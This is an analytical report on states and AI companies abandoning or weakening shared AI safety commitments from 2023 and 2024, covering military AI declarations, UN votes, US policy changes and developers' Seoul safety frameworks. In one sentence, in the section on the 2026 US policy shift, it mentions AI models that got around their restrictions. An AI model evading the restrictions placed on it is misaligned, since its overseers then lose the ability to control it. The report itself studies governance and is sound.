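# When a leading state or developer abandons shared AI safety commitments

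## What counts as a shared AI safety commitment, and what counts as abandoning one?

Between February 2023 and November 2024, governments and AI companies made joint promises to develop AI safely and keep humans responsible for its military use. Some concern "frontier" models, which are general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most capable existing AI. Others concern weapons, combat decisions and the control of nuclear forces. Only one of the nine best-known promises is a treaty, and the other eight have no legal force. Since 2025, several of the most powerful states and companies have stopped renewing or carrying out their promises.

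A shared commitment is a promise on AI safety that a state or developer makes to other states or developers, or jointly with them, whether or not it is legally binding. This definition includes some statements so weak that it is hard to say what would break them, but a definition limited to binding law would leave almost nothing to study. Purely domestic measures do not count. A president who repeals a predecessor's executive order on AI may be making a mistake, but is not abandoning a shared commitment, because the order was not a promise to anyone abroad.

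### The forms a commitment can take

Only a treaty creates legal obligations. In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature. The United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day, but a state becomes a party only when it ratifies. It then has legal obligations to the other parties and must follow set rules to leave.

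Most of the promises are looser political declarations, which states endorse without accepting any legal obligation. No court can hear a complaint about a broken declaration, and a state can stop following one without telling anyone. Declarations still differ a good deal in strength, as their verbs show. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU "resolved" to cooperate on the risks of frontier AI, to support a network of scientific research on them and to keep talking. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains no limit on what any of them may build. The US-led *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* is firmer. It lists ten measures that states "should" take with military AI, from legal reviews to the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended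 ways, and six things that endorsing states "will" do. The six include applying the measures and releasing information about how they apply them, which an outsider could at least check.

Governments sometimes write such a text for others to follow. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, did so in October 2023 with the Hiroshima code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) describes the code as "voluntary guidance" that companies, universities and public bodies may endorse. The G7 leaders (2023) pledged to keep it under review.

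A vote for a UN General Assembly resolution commits a state to even less. The Assembly's disarmament resolutions are recommendations and do not bind even the states that vote for them. A yes vote publicly records a state's position, and the Assembly may well ask for that position again the next year. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) follows three such resolutions, one each year from 2023 to 2025, on lethal autonomous weapons (weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without a human). The 2024 resolution provided for two days of talks in New York, which 96 states attended in May 2025. A yes vote counts as a promise, though a debatable one, to the extent that the text asks something of its supporters. A large state's switch from yes to no is also too public a reversal to leave out of the record.

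Companies make a joint pledge to a government, and each then carries it out through its own policy. In July 2023 the White House announced a pledge from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (*Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*). Eight more companies joined in September (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*, 2023), and Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024 (Ayyub and Shakil, *Apple signs on to voluntary US scheme to manage AI risks*, 2024). The pledge's eight points include attacking one's own models to find their flaws ("red-teaming"), protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and publishing reports on what models can and cannot do (White House, *Ensuring, Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, 2023). Points that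 mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than any on the market in mid-2023.

The Seoul Commitments, which sixteen companies made to the British and South Korean governments in May 2024, repeat those eight points almost one for one. Nine companies made both pledges. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) added a duty for each company to publish its own safety framework, with thresholds for intolerable risk. The joint text leaves the thresholds to the companies, so most of the specific content is in separate documents that each company writes and can change.

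### What states and companies promised in 2023 and 2024

Two of the nine promises come from REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain), a series of summits that the Netherlands and South Korea started. At each summit, ministers, companies and academics meet for two days, and states may endorse a text at the end. The summits took place in The Hague in February 2023, Seoul in September 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

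The Hague text, the Call to Action by REAIM (2023), has 25 numbered paragraphs, of which seven open with "We recognise" and four with "We invite". It comes closest to a promise where endorsers say they "will work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using military AI, and where they commit to continuing the dialogue. The Seoul text, the Blueprint for Action by REAIM (2024), covers testing, legal review and training more fully, but its endorsers "commit" three times in twenty paragraphs, each time to further discussion or to helping other countries build expertise.

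The number of endorsers varies by source and date. In *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*, the Dutch foreign minister, Hoekstra (2023), claimed more than 60 endorsers for the Call to Action, while *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from RSIS, a Singapore school of international studies, gives more than 50. For the Blueprint, *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives 61, out of more than 90 states at the ministers' meeting. The US-led declaration gained endorsers over time. It had 32 by 1 November 2023, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023), and 45 later that month, according to Wang's *US-led AI declaration on responsible military use sees 45 countries join*. By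 late October 2024 it had close to 60, according to a senior Pentagon official cited by DefenseScoop (2024).

The last promise of the period came in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons (Future of Life Institute, *Responsible AI in Nuclear Domain*, 2025).

| Date | Commitment | Who joined | Legally binding? |
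|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 2023 | REAIM Call to Action, The Hague | More than 60 states by Hoekstra's count, more than 50 by RSIS's; the US and China both among them | No |
| 16 February 2023 (launch) | US Political Declaration on military AI | 32 states by 1 November 2023, close to 60 by October 2024; China absent | No |
| July 2023 | White House voluntary commitments | Seven companies, then eight more in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024 | No |
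| 30 October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code of conduct | The G7 leaders welcomed it; any organisation developing advanced AI may follow it | No |
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, including the US and China, and the EU; New Zealand in October 2024 | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Seoul Commitments | Sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East, including China's Zhipu.ai | No |
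| 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe AI convention | The US, Britain and the EU among the first signatories | Yes, for those that ratify |
| 10 September 2024 | REAIM Blueprint for Action, Seoul | 61 states, including the US; China absent | No |
| 16 November 2024 | Biden–Xi statement on nuclear weapons | The US and China | No |

### Routes of abandonment

Abandoning a commitment means ceasing to be bound by it after accepting it. Russia's name is missing from the Blueprint, but this is not abandonment, because Russia was never offered the text. DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* reports that the hosts had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

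A party also does not abandon a promise that expires on its own terms. The companies in the White House pledge intended it to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. A change of president does not meet that condition, but it is less clear whose regulations would. A company could argue that the European Union's rules for general-purpose models have already met it.

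That leaves six routes, and the evidence one would need differs for each.

- Formal withdrawal is notice, under a treaty's own terms or general treaty law, that a state will no longer be a party. It leaves a dated document behind. It also has no application to eight of the nine promises above, since there is no legal tie for a state or company to cut.
- A party refuses a successor text when it declines a later document meant to renew or extend, within the same process, a commitment it had accepted. The only trace may be a gap in a list of names, and lists change. RSIS counted 40 endorsers of the 2026 REAIM text three weeks after the summit; the list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has 45.
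- Reversing a vote means voting against a resolution after voting for its predecessor. The United States did this on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2025, as Bruun and colleagues record. Israel also voted no in 2025, but it had abstained the year before and so had nothing to reverse.
- Dormancy is the state of a commitment that nobody has revoked but whose meetings, staff or reporting have stopped. It is the hardest route to date, because nothing happens on any particular day. A delay is not enough: the third REAIM summit slipped from September 2025 to February 2026, and then took place.
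- Rewriting means changing the document that carries a promise so that it asks for less. It suits companies best, since they hold the pen, and one usually has to compare the old version with the new one line by line to see it.
- Non-compliance while still professing the promise is the route of a party that keeps its name on the list and does something else. A single lapse does not qualify. A company that published its Seoul framework a month late missed a deadline. If it still had none years afterwards, and went on calling itself a signatory, the promise would no longer be holding it to anything.

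### Three hard cases

China endorsed the Call to Action at The Hague in 2023 but did not endorse the Blueprint at Seoul in 2024. The obvious defence is that China declined new commitments while keeping its old ones. It never revoked its endorsement of the Call to Action, and Lee reported in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out* that government representatives at Seoul described the Blueprint as more "action-oriented" than the earlier document.

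The new promise that drew most attention was on nuclear weapons. The headline of AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024) overstates the matter, since the Blueprint bans nothing and mentions nuclear weapons in only part of one of its twenty paragraphs. That passage calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* shows the same wording in a working paper that the United States, France and Britain submitted to a nuclear non-proliferation conference in 2022. Two months after Seoul, Xi agreed with Biden on a shorter wording that covered only the decision itself, so China probably did not object to the principle. It may have disliked the breadth of the Blueprint's wording, which seems to cover intelligence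 and warning systems, or its association with those three countries, or something else in the text.

China's refusal to endorse the Blueprint in 2024 counts as a mild form of abandonment. When a declaration has no legal force, other states can do little to hold a state to it except ask it to endorse the same principles again. Endorsing the Blueprint would have done that, since it expressly builds on the Call to Action and restates its core, that military AI must comply with international law and that humans remain responsible for it. China did not withdraw its earlier endorsement, but it declined to renew it alongside the other states. It abandoned only the principles that appear in both texts, which do not include the nuclear passage. The United States endorsed both texts but not REAIM's *Pathways to Action* (2026), which builds on them in the same way, so anyone who counts that as abandonment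 must also count China's refusal.

Britain's similar-looking case does not count as abandonment. In February 2025 it declined to sign the statement of the AI Action Summit in Paris, the third in the series that had begun at Bletchley Park. At Bletchley, Britain had promised cooperation and research on frontier risks, and further dialogue. It had never promised to sign later summits' statements, and refusing one chiefly about inclusive and sustainable AI withdrew none of its Bletchley promises. The American refusal on the same day, taken by itself, does not count either.

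This verdict is open to challenge because Paris belonged to the same series of summits as Bletchley, so its statement could be called a successor text and judged by the rule applied to China. The answer depends on how much of the earlier promise the later text renews. That is a matter of degree, and a reader who finds more of Bletchley in the Paris statement could fairly decide the other way. China's earlier absence at Seoul comes closer to abandonment. At the AI summit there in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI, which directly continued the Bletchley agenda. China had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration but was not among them, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024).

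The company case is the most open to dispute. Suppose a developer's framework forbids training a model past some level of capability until certain security measures are in place, and the developer deletes that rule. Although the developer wrote the rule alone, it had promised two governments, jointly with fifteen other companies, that it would set risk thresholds and, in extreme cases, would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below them. The company's own rule defines what that promise means in practice. Deleting it therefore counts as abandonment by rewriting if the remaining framework no longer meets the joint pledge. The deletion does not count if the developer replaces the rule with an equally strict one, or if the old rule went further than the pledge required.

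The Seoul Commitments let a company change its approach to the agreed outcomes if it explains the change publicly. This gives a developer a good reply to the charge of abandonment, but the permission does not cover giving up on an outcome. Even a permitted change can be an abandonment, just as a state can leave a treaty without breaking its rules. A company's rule can also be part of a shared commitment even if it is older than the pledge. Anthropic, for example, published its first framework in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. Once a company presents such a document to others as fulfilling a joint promise, it can no longer treat later cuts to it as a purely private matter.

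## Which commitments have leading states given up?

The United States made most of the changes between January 2025 and December 2026, mainly to its commitments on military AI. It stopped running its own declaration on the subject, voted against two UN resolutions after supporting their predecessors, and declined to endorse the third REAIM text. China endorsed neither the second REAIM text nor the third. Britain changed far less than its refusal to sign the Paris summit statement might suggest.

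### The American declaration on military AI

The Biden administration built a process around its Political Declaration, with a plenary meeting and working groups. According to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, this process stopped when the administration changed in 2025. The article gives no exact date and mentions no announcement.

In June 2025 the UN secretary-general published a report on military AI that, as Bruun and colleagues note, still listed the declaration among the initiatives that states were leading. The declaration is therefore dormant in the sense defined above. Any endorsing state can still apply its ten measures, but no longer has the meetings where it could find out whether the others, above all the United States, were applying them. Only one article reports the stop, but its account fits what the United States did over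 the following year.

### Two reversed votes at the United Nations

On 1 December 2025 the United States voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on AI in the military domain. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia also voted against it (UN, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*). The United States had voted for the first resolution under the same title, in 2024 (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). The Netherlands and South Korea sponsored that resolution, and only North Korea and Russia opposed it in committee, by the UN's count.

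At the same session, the United States changed its vote on autonomous weapons from yes to no. In the roll call of 2 December 2024, recorded in the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), the United States and Britain voted yes, China and Israel abstained, and Russia voted no. A year later, six states voted no: Belarus, North Korea and Russia, which had also voted no in 2024; Israel, which had abstained; and the United States and Burundi, which had voted yes.

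A reversed vote means less if the later resolution is more demanding, as it was on military AI. The 2024 text requested that the secretary-general collect states' views, while the 2025 text provided for three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026. On autonomous weapons, the earlier text provided for two days of talks in New York, while the later one only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. The later text also called on states to complete the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations".

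The objection was probably to that last phrase. The Assembly voted separately on several paragraphs, and Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) gives the counts. In the plenary, no state voted against the paragraph encouraging exchanges, so the United States did not vote against further talks as such, even though it then opposed the whole resolution. Five states voted against the paragraph on negotiations, but the counts do not identify them. American opposition also helped weaken the outcome of a November 2026 conference on these weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

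The American delegation said it feared the military AI resolution was an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards a global regime with central control over the technology and over American forces. According to Just Security, the same statement also objected that deciding the future of AI at the UN would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation.

This is far-fetched as a description of three days of informal talks, but quite reasonable as a forecast. The secretary-general had asked for a dedicated UN process on military AI, and Bruun and colleagues regard the Geneva exchanges as a possible step towards one. Just Security thought the exchanges would probably lead to an open-ended working group, a formal UN body that any member state can join. So the United States seems to have changed its vote because of where it expected the text to lead. Its reported objections are to the forum, not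 to the principle that humans must answer for what military AI does. The reversal is therefore narrower than the vote alone suggests, though other states still lost a public yes vote from the most important military developer of AI.

### The refusal at A Coruña

The United States endorsed both earlier REAIM texts but refused to endorse Pathways to Action in February 2026, which makes it the clearest case of a state declining a successor text. Just Security reported before the summit that the United States had helped drive the first two meetings but would take no active part in leading the third.

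Two general policy documents come closest to giving an official reason. In January 2026 the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, released an AI strategy that called for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism". According to Just Security, the only limit the strategy accepted on military AI was that its use be lawful. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration had already complained that "too many" international efforts promoted burdensome regulation, or cultural agendas at odds with American values (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026, *AI Policies for Defense and Security*).

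Neither complaint fits Pathways to Action very well, because the text is a set of non-binding principles on matters such as human responsibility for AI-driven weapons and clear chains of command. Gamereactor's *USA og Kina nekter å undertegne internasjonal erklæring om militær kunstig intelligens*, which draws on Reuters, reports that officials at the summit had a simpler worry, that a state which restrains itself may fall behind rivals that do not.

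### The 2026 memorandum and the rule on nuclear launch

In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, which set rules for how American defence and intelligence agencies use AI. On 5 June 2026 President Trump replaced it with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which rescinds the Biden memorandum "and associated guidance".

Both memoranda are domestic measures, but the change matters because the United States had told other states that it would apply certain principles to its own forces, and it would do that through rules like these. As with a company that rewrites its safety framework, the test is whether the new rules still meet the joint promise.

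The new memorandum largely keeps the measures in the Political Declaration. It makes commanders and heads of agencies accountable for lawful use "at every level of command". It also requires systems to be tested and controllable, meaning that people can monitor how they operate and take corrective action. This is close to the Declaration's measure on switching off systems that behave in unintended ways.

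Commentators disagree about how much has changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. Nguyen and Horowitz, both former officials, take a milder view in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who worked on autonomy policy at the Pentagon, finds more continuity than change, though he doubts that this White House will act on its own language on accountability. The White House's *Fact Sheet* claims a break with the Biden memorandum, which it calls outdated and blames for "ideological mandates" and a dangerous dependence on single suppliers.

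These readings conflict less than they seem to. The memorandum's first aim is rapid adoption, so the priorities have clearly changed. The duties that correspond to the international promises matter more here, and they have changed much less. Some of those duties had not yet been written in June. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons and provided for a classified annex on the same timetable. The rewritten policy mostly preserves the commitments so far, but a weaker directive could amount to abandoning them.

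The rule on nuclear weapons is harder to trace. A framework that accompanied the Biden memorandum banned a few uses of AI and allowed no official to waive the bans. Arms Control Today's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security* quotes the ban on using AI to remove a human "in the loop" from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense (2024) described this as reaffirming longstanding American policy. The wording is also almost identical to the nuclear passage in the Seoul Blueprint, which the United States endorsed.

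The public text of the 2026 memorandum does not mention nuclear weapons. The framework is the most obvious reading of "associated guidance", so the written ban is probably no longer in force, unless the classified annex restores it.

The core of the rule survives in the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, where Congress set a policy on AI in nuclear command that a president cannot repeal by memorandum. According to *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, a summary by the advocacy group Encode, the act keeps the decision to use nuclear weapons under human judgment while allowing AI in early warning and strategic communications. The 2026 memorandum indirectly gives the rule some support by defining the chain of command as a succession of "individuals", a term that does not obviously include machines.

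The rule that a human makes the decision has survived, and so has the substance of what Biden and Xi affirmed in November 2024. The broader protection, which also covered the actions that inform the decision, no longer has a clear public basis in American policy. This is a real loss because, as Klare reports, many experts worry that false or corrupted data in an AI-assisted command system could lead to a hasty launch, even if a human gives the order. But the missing rule doesn't prove that practice has changed, and the annex may contain a replacement. This is at most a partial and provisional abandonment by rewriting.

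The previous December, the United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against a Mexican resolution on AI in nuclear command systems. That vote is not further evidence of an abandoned commitment. The resolution was new, so none of them reversed an earlier vote. It also demanded human control over command, control and communications systems in general, pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons. A state can hold that only a human may order a launch and still refuse both the broader requirement for human control and the reference to elimination. Britain, France and the United States had jointly put the launch principle in writing in 2022, and their vote against Mexico's text did not withdraw any part of it.

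### The civilian side in Washington

On his first day in office, 20 January 2025, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, the Biden order that had directed federal agencies to test AI models and assess their risks. Three days later he signed another order, which *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes as an instruction to end every measure the Biden administration had adopted to regulate advanced models. This was a large change in American policy, but it was purely domestic and so did not abandon a shared commitment.

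Two later US decisions drew more attention abroad but were not abandonments either. At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vice President Vance warned against excessive regulation, and the United States did not sign the summit's statement, which it had never promised to sign. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre kept the voluntary testing agreements with developers, emphasising cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also took on the task of resisting foreign rules that the administration considers burdensome. The United States had promised at Bletchley to support research on frontier risks, and the renamed centre does not break that promise because it still tests models for those risks.

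How the United States has treated the UN's scientific panel on AI is harder to classify. In August 2025 the General Assembly agreed to set up a panel of 40 experts and a global dialogue on AI governance. The UN recorded that the decision was made by consensus, so the United States let it through without asking for a vote. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against. AP (2026) quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". She also complained that the members had not been selected transparently.

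Her second complaint was about appointments, but her first challenged the panel's existence. The same administration had allowed the panel six months earlier, so a change of president can't explain the shift. Still, a state that stays silent during a consensus accepts less than one that votes yes. The United States has no recorded yes vote from before it voted no, so the case falls just outside the definition of a reversed vote.

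By the autumn the refusal had become a general doctrine. At the Security Council in September 2026, the American representative firmly opposed global governance of AI and any transfer of responsibility to international organisations, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). On 19 November Trump told leaders at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation", and that his country would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026). He did not take back any particular promise by saying this. None of the promises of 2023 and 2024 set up a global regulator, and a state can oppose one while keeping fully to the Bletchley Declaration. The speech is better evidence of which promises the United States will not make in future.

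### Signs of a more cautious American line

In the same speech Trump said of AI that "we have to be careful" and that it had "some bad elements", a different tone from early 2025. Policy had begun to change some months before. An executive order of 2 June 2026 authorised the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, to determine when an AI system is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". It also told the agency to set up a process for developers to voluntarily submit such models for government review before release. Klare reads this order and the memorandum of the same week as a more cautious stance. He attributes the change partly to models that had got around their restrictions, and partly to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding software flaws.

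He reads the memorandum more generously than Small Wars Journal does, and perhaps too generously. Several of the memorandum's safeguards protect the military from its suppliers by ensuring that no company can disable or alter a system the armed forces depend on. These safeguards reflect the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over contract terms at least as much as any new worry about the technology. The June order is better evidence of caution because it concerns flaws in the models themselves.

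Government testing of frontier models continued after the change of administration, but different agencies now do it. Under Biden, a civilian standards agency handled the testing while the government pressed for shared international norms, as Nguyen explains (Nguyen and Horowitz). The 2026 memorandum moves testing for national security into the agencies that use the systems. The United States has kept much of the safety work but dropped much of the sharing. Other states may still benefit from models that American agencies have tested, but they have no promise that the testing will continue.

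### China

China's main change came before this period, when it refused to endorse the Seoul Blueprint. According to Just Security, its main reason was the Blueprint's language on human involvement in nuclear decisions. China also declined to endorse the text presented at A Coruña in February 2026, as did the United States.

Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese foreign ministry's account of what its delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit. Li said that states should comply with international humanitarian law, keep weapon systems under human control at all times and give up "the obsession with absolute military advantage". He also said that the UN should play its due role. On the main principles, this goes at least as far as the Call to Action that China endorsed in 2023, but the ministry's account does not explain why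 China would not sign the declaration.

Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, offered an unofficial explanation. He wrote that China found "responsible use" too vague and feared that the framework would entrench the lead of Western states that had moved first. He also wrote that China was catching up in military AI and wanted room to develop it. These reasons conflict, since a text too vague to bind anyone can hardly deprive China of room to develop weapons. The wish to keep its options open may well have mattered more than the vague wording, but Jin's article is weak evidence of the government's motives.

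China's official preference for the UN explains part of its record. China voted for the members of the scientific panel that the United States opposed. According to CNews, its ambassador, Fu Cong, accused "some major powers" at the Security Council in September 2026 of trying to preserve their technological superiority through monopoly, while China called for restrictions and close cooperation. But China abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN in both 2024 and 2025, although it says it favours that forum. China did not abandon a commitment by abstaining both times, but the abstentions suggest that the forum is not its only difficulty with texts that affect its own weapons.

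### Britain

Britain has kept its position on military AI. It endorsed Pathways to Action and co-sponsored the 2025 resolution that the United States voted against. It voted for the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons and neither voted against the next one nor abstained on it. When it voted against Mexico's nuclear text, it was refusing a new commitment rather than giving up an existing one.

Britain's visible changes were on the civilian side, in February 2025. The government said it did not sign the Paris statement because the text gave too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. A few days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons or cyber-attacks, and would not work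 on bias or free speech. The institute's work still covers the kind of danger for which Britain convened the Bletchley summit, and by funding that research the government is doing what it promised there, though a critic could call this a narrower idea of safety.

Although Britain and the United States refused the Paris statement together, their stated reasons were nearly opposite.

### The record by route of abandonment

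| Date | What the state did | Route |
|---|---|---|
| **United States** | | |
| 20 January 2025 | Revoked Executive Order 14110 | None: a domestic measure |
| 2025 | Stopped the Political Declaration process | Dormancy |
| February 2025 | Declined the Paris statement | None: no earlier promise to sign |
| June 2025 | Renamed its AI Safety Institute | None: testing continues |
| December 2025 | Voted against the military AI resolution | Reversing a vote |
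| December 2025 | Voted against the autonomous weapons resolution | Reversing a vote |
| December 2025 | Voted against the nuclear command resolution | None: a new text |
| February 2026 | Declined REAIM's Pathways to Action | Refusing a successor text |
| February 2026 | Voted against the members of the UN scientific panel | Borderline: close to reversing a vote, but with no recorded yes |
| 5 June 2026 | Replaced the Biden memorandum on AI and national security | Rewriting, in part and provisionally: the wider nuclear rule |
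| 19 November 2026 | Rejected "globalist regulation" at APEC | None: no specific promise withdrawn |
| November 2026 | Voted against Russia's AI draft | None: a new and disputed text |
| **China** | | |
| December 2025 | Abstained on autonomous weapons | None: the same vote as in 2024 |
| February 2026 | Declined REAIM's Pathways to Action | Refusing a successor text, for the second time |
| **Britain** | | |
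| February 2025 | Declined the Paris statement | None: no earlier promise to sign |
| February 2025 | Renamed its AI Safety Institute | None: research on severe risks continues |
| December 2025 | Voted against the nuclear command resolution | None: a new text |

No entry in the table is a formal withdrawal, a route open only to states that have ratified the Council of Europe convention.

### The vote on Russia's resolution

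In late November 2026 the UN General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI by 79 votes to 57. China, India and Brazil voted in favour, and the United States voted against. The draft's title offered support for the UN scientific panel and the global dialogue, as 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026) reports, so on its face the US vote looks like another abandonment. But Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the West had resisted the passages on sharing technology and on preventing a few companies and states from monopolising AI.

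A vote against the draft is hard to read as abandoning the panel, because many of the panel's supporters also opposed the draft. The European Union had welcomed the consensus that created the panel in 2025, yet Ireland, speaking for the EU, argued against the draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) summarises the debate. Ireland complained that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the substantive discussions had taken place. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain pointed out that the text lacked consensus, and Japan, Switzerland and Norway voted no as well.

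The United States objected instead that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others. That objection may have been sincere, or it may have covered the dislike of the whole enterprise that Lovelace had made plain in February. Either way, opposing the draft did not amount to abandoning a commitment, because the United States had never voted for an earlier version or promised to support one, and the panel and the dialogue already existed under the resolution of August 2025. Its break with the panel came in the February vote, when most of the states that later opposed Russia's draft voted the other way.

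## Which commitments have leading developers given up?

By June 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened the parts of their safety policies in which they promised, in different words, to hold back a model that they could not make safe enough. Some had made the promise depend on what their rivals do. These changes matter most because they affect the sixteen companies' most demanding promise at Seoul in May 2024. Other changes, such as Google's decision to drop its pledge on weapons, were large but concerned matters that the Seoul commitments did not cover.

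### The promise not to develop or deploy

The Seoul Commitments, published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments, have eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes: companies manage the risks of their frontier models, are accountable for doing so, and are open about how they do it. Under paragraph II, each company sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. Under paragraph IV, a company develops or deploys a model further only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. That paragraph ends with the document's strictest promise, that "in the extreme" the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no mitigation can keep the risks below the thresholds.

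The commitments contain no exception for competition, so a signatory may not release a dangerous model without safeguards even if a rival does. But each company defines its own thresholds, which can rest on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or "other relevant risk factors". A company could count only the risk its model adds beyond that of similar existing models, and its threshold would then shift as rivals release new ones. The commitments limit this discretion a little, since companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate, and it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed them.

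A bolder defence appeals to the permission to change approach if the reasons are published, but it reads that permission too literally. The permission covers paragraphs I to VIII, including the promise in paragraph IV not to develop, so a literal reading would let a company drop that promise altogether by explaining why. But the permission rests on "the evolving state of the science", which does not include a rival's conduct. It would also be strange if a promise about extreme cases stopped applying when one arose.

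A company breaks the Seoul commitments if it publishes no framework, or if it develops or releases a model above its own thresholds. If it only rewrites its policy to permit such a model, it has narrowed its promise but may not yet have broken it.

### What the compliance scores measure

The companies had promised to publish their frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025. On 19 February, The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported that most of the sixteen had failed to keep at least one part of the promise, including Meta, Mistral and xAI. Its tracker mainly judged the policies as written, and considered how companies applied them only where there was evidence. The headline finding is also strict, since it groups companies that have incomplete frameworks with those that have none.

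*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research group that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with published safety policies in December 2025. Twenty companies had joined the Seoul Commitments by then. Ten of the original sixteen signatories are on METR's list. The other six were ten months past the deadline for publishing a policy: IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai.

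The most careful scoring of compliance covers the earlier White House pledge. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues split the pledge's eight points into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to all sixteen companies that had signed. Two of the researchers scored each of the 480 cases separately, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three-quarters of the cases and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors.

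The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple, which had joined only that July, scored lowest, at 13 percent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models.

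These figures measure disclosure more than conduct. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't disclose this scored zero, although only one of the eight points required it to publish anything. Some high scores are also misleading. Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, partly because half of them made no models that produce either. Wang and colleagues also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other behaviour contradicted them. The scores are still a useful baseline because they show that much of the first joint pledge could not be verified even before companies began to rewrite their policies.

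The broadest assessment from 2026 is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute could not verify what the companies told it. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The grades are best read as the verdict of strict critics, and the index is more useful for its findings about which promises the companies changed.

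| Company | White House pledge: score on evidence to end of 2024 | Seoul framework, June 2026 | Index grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
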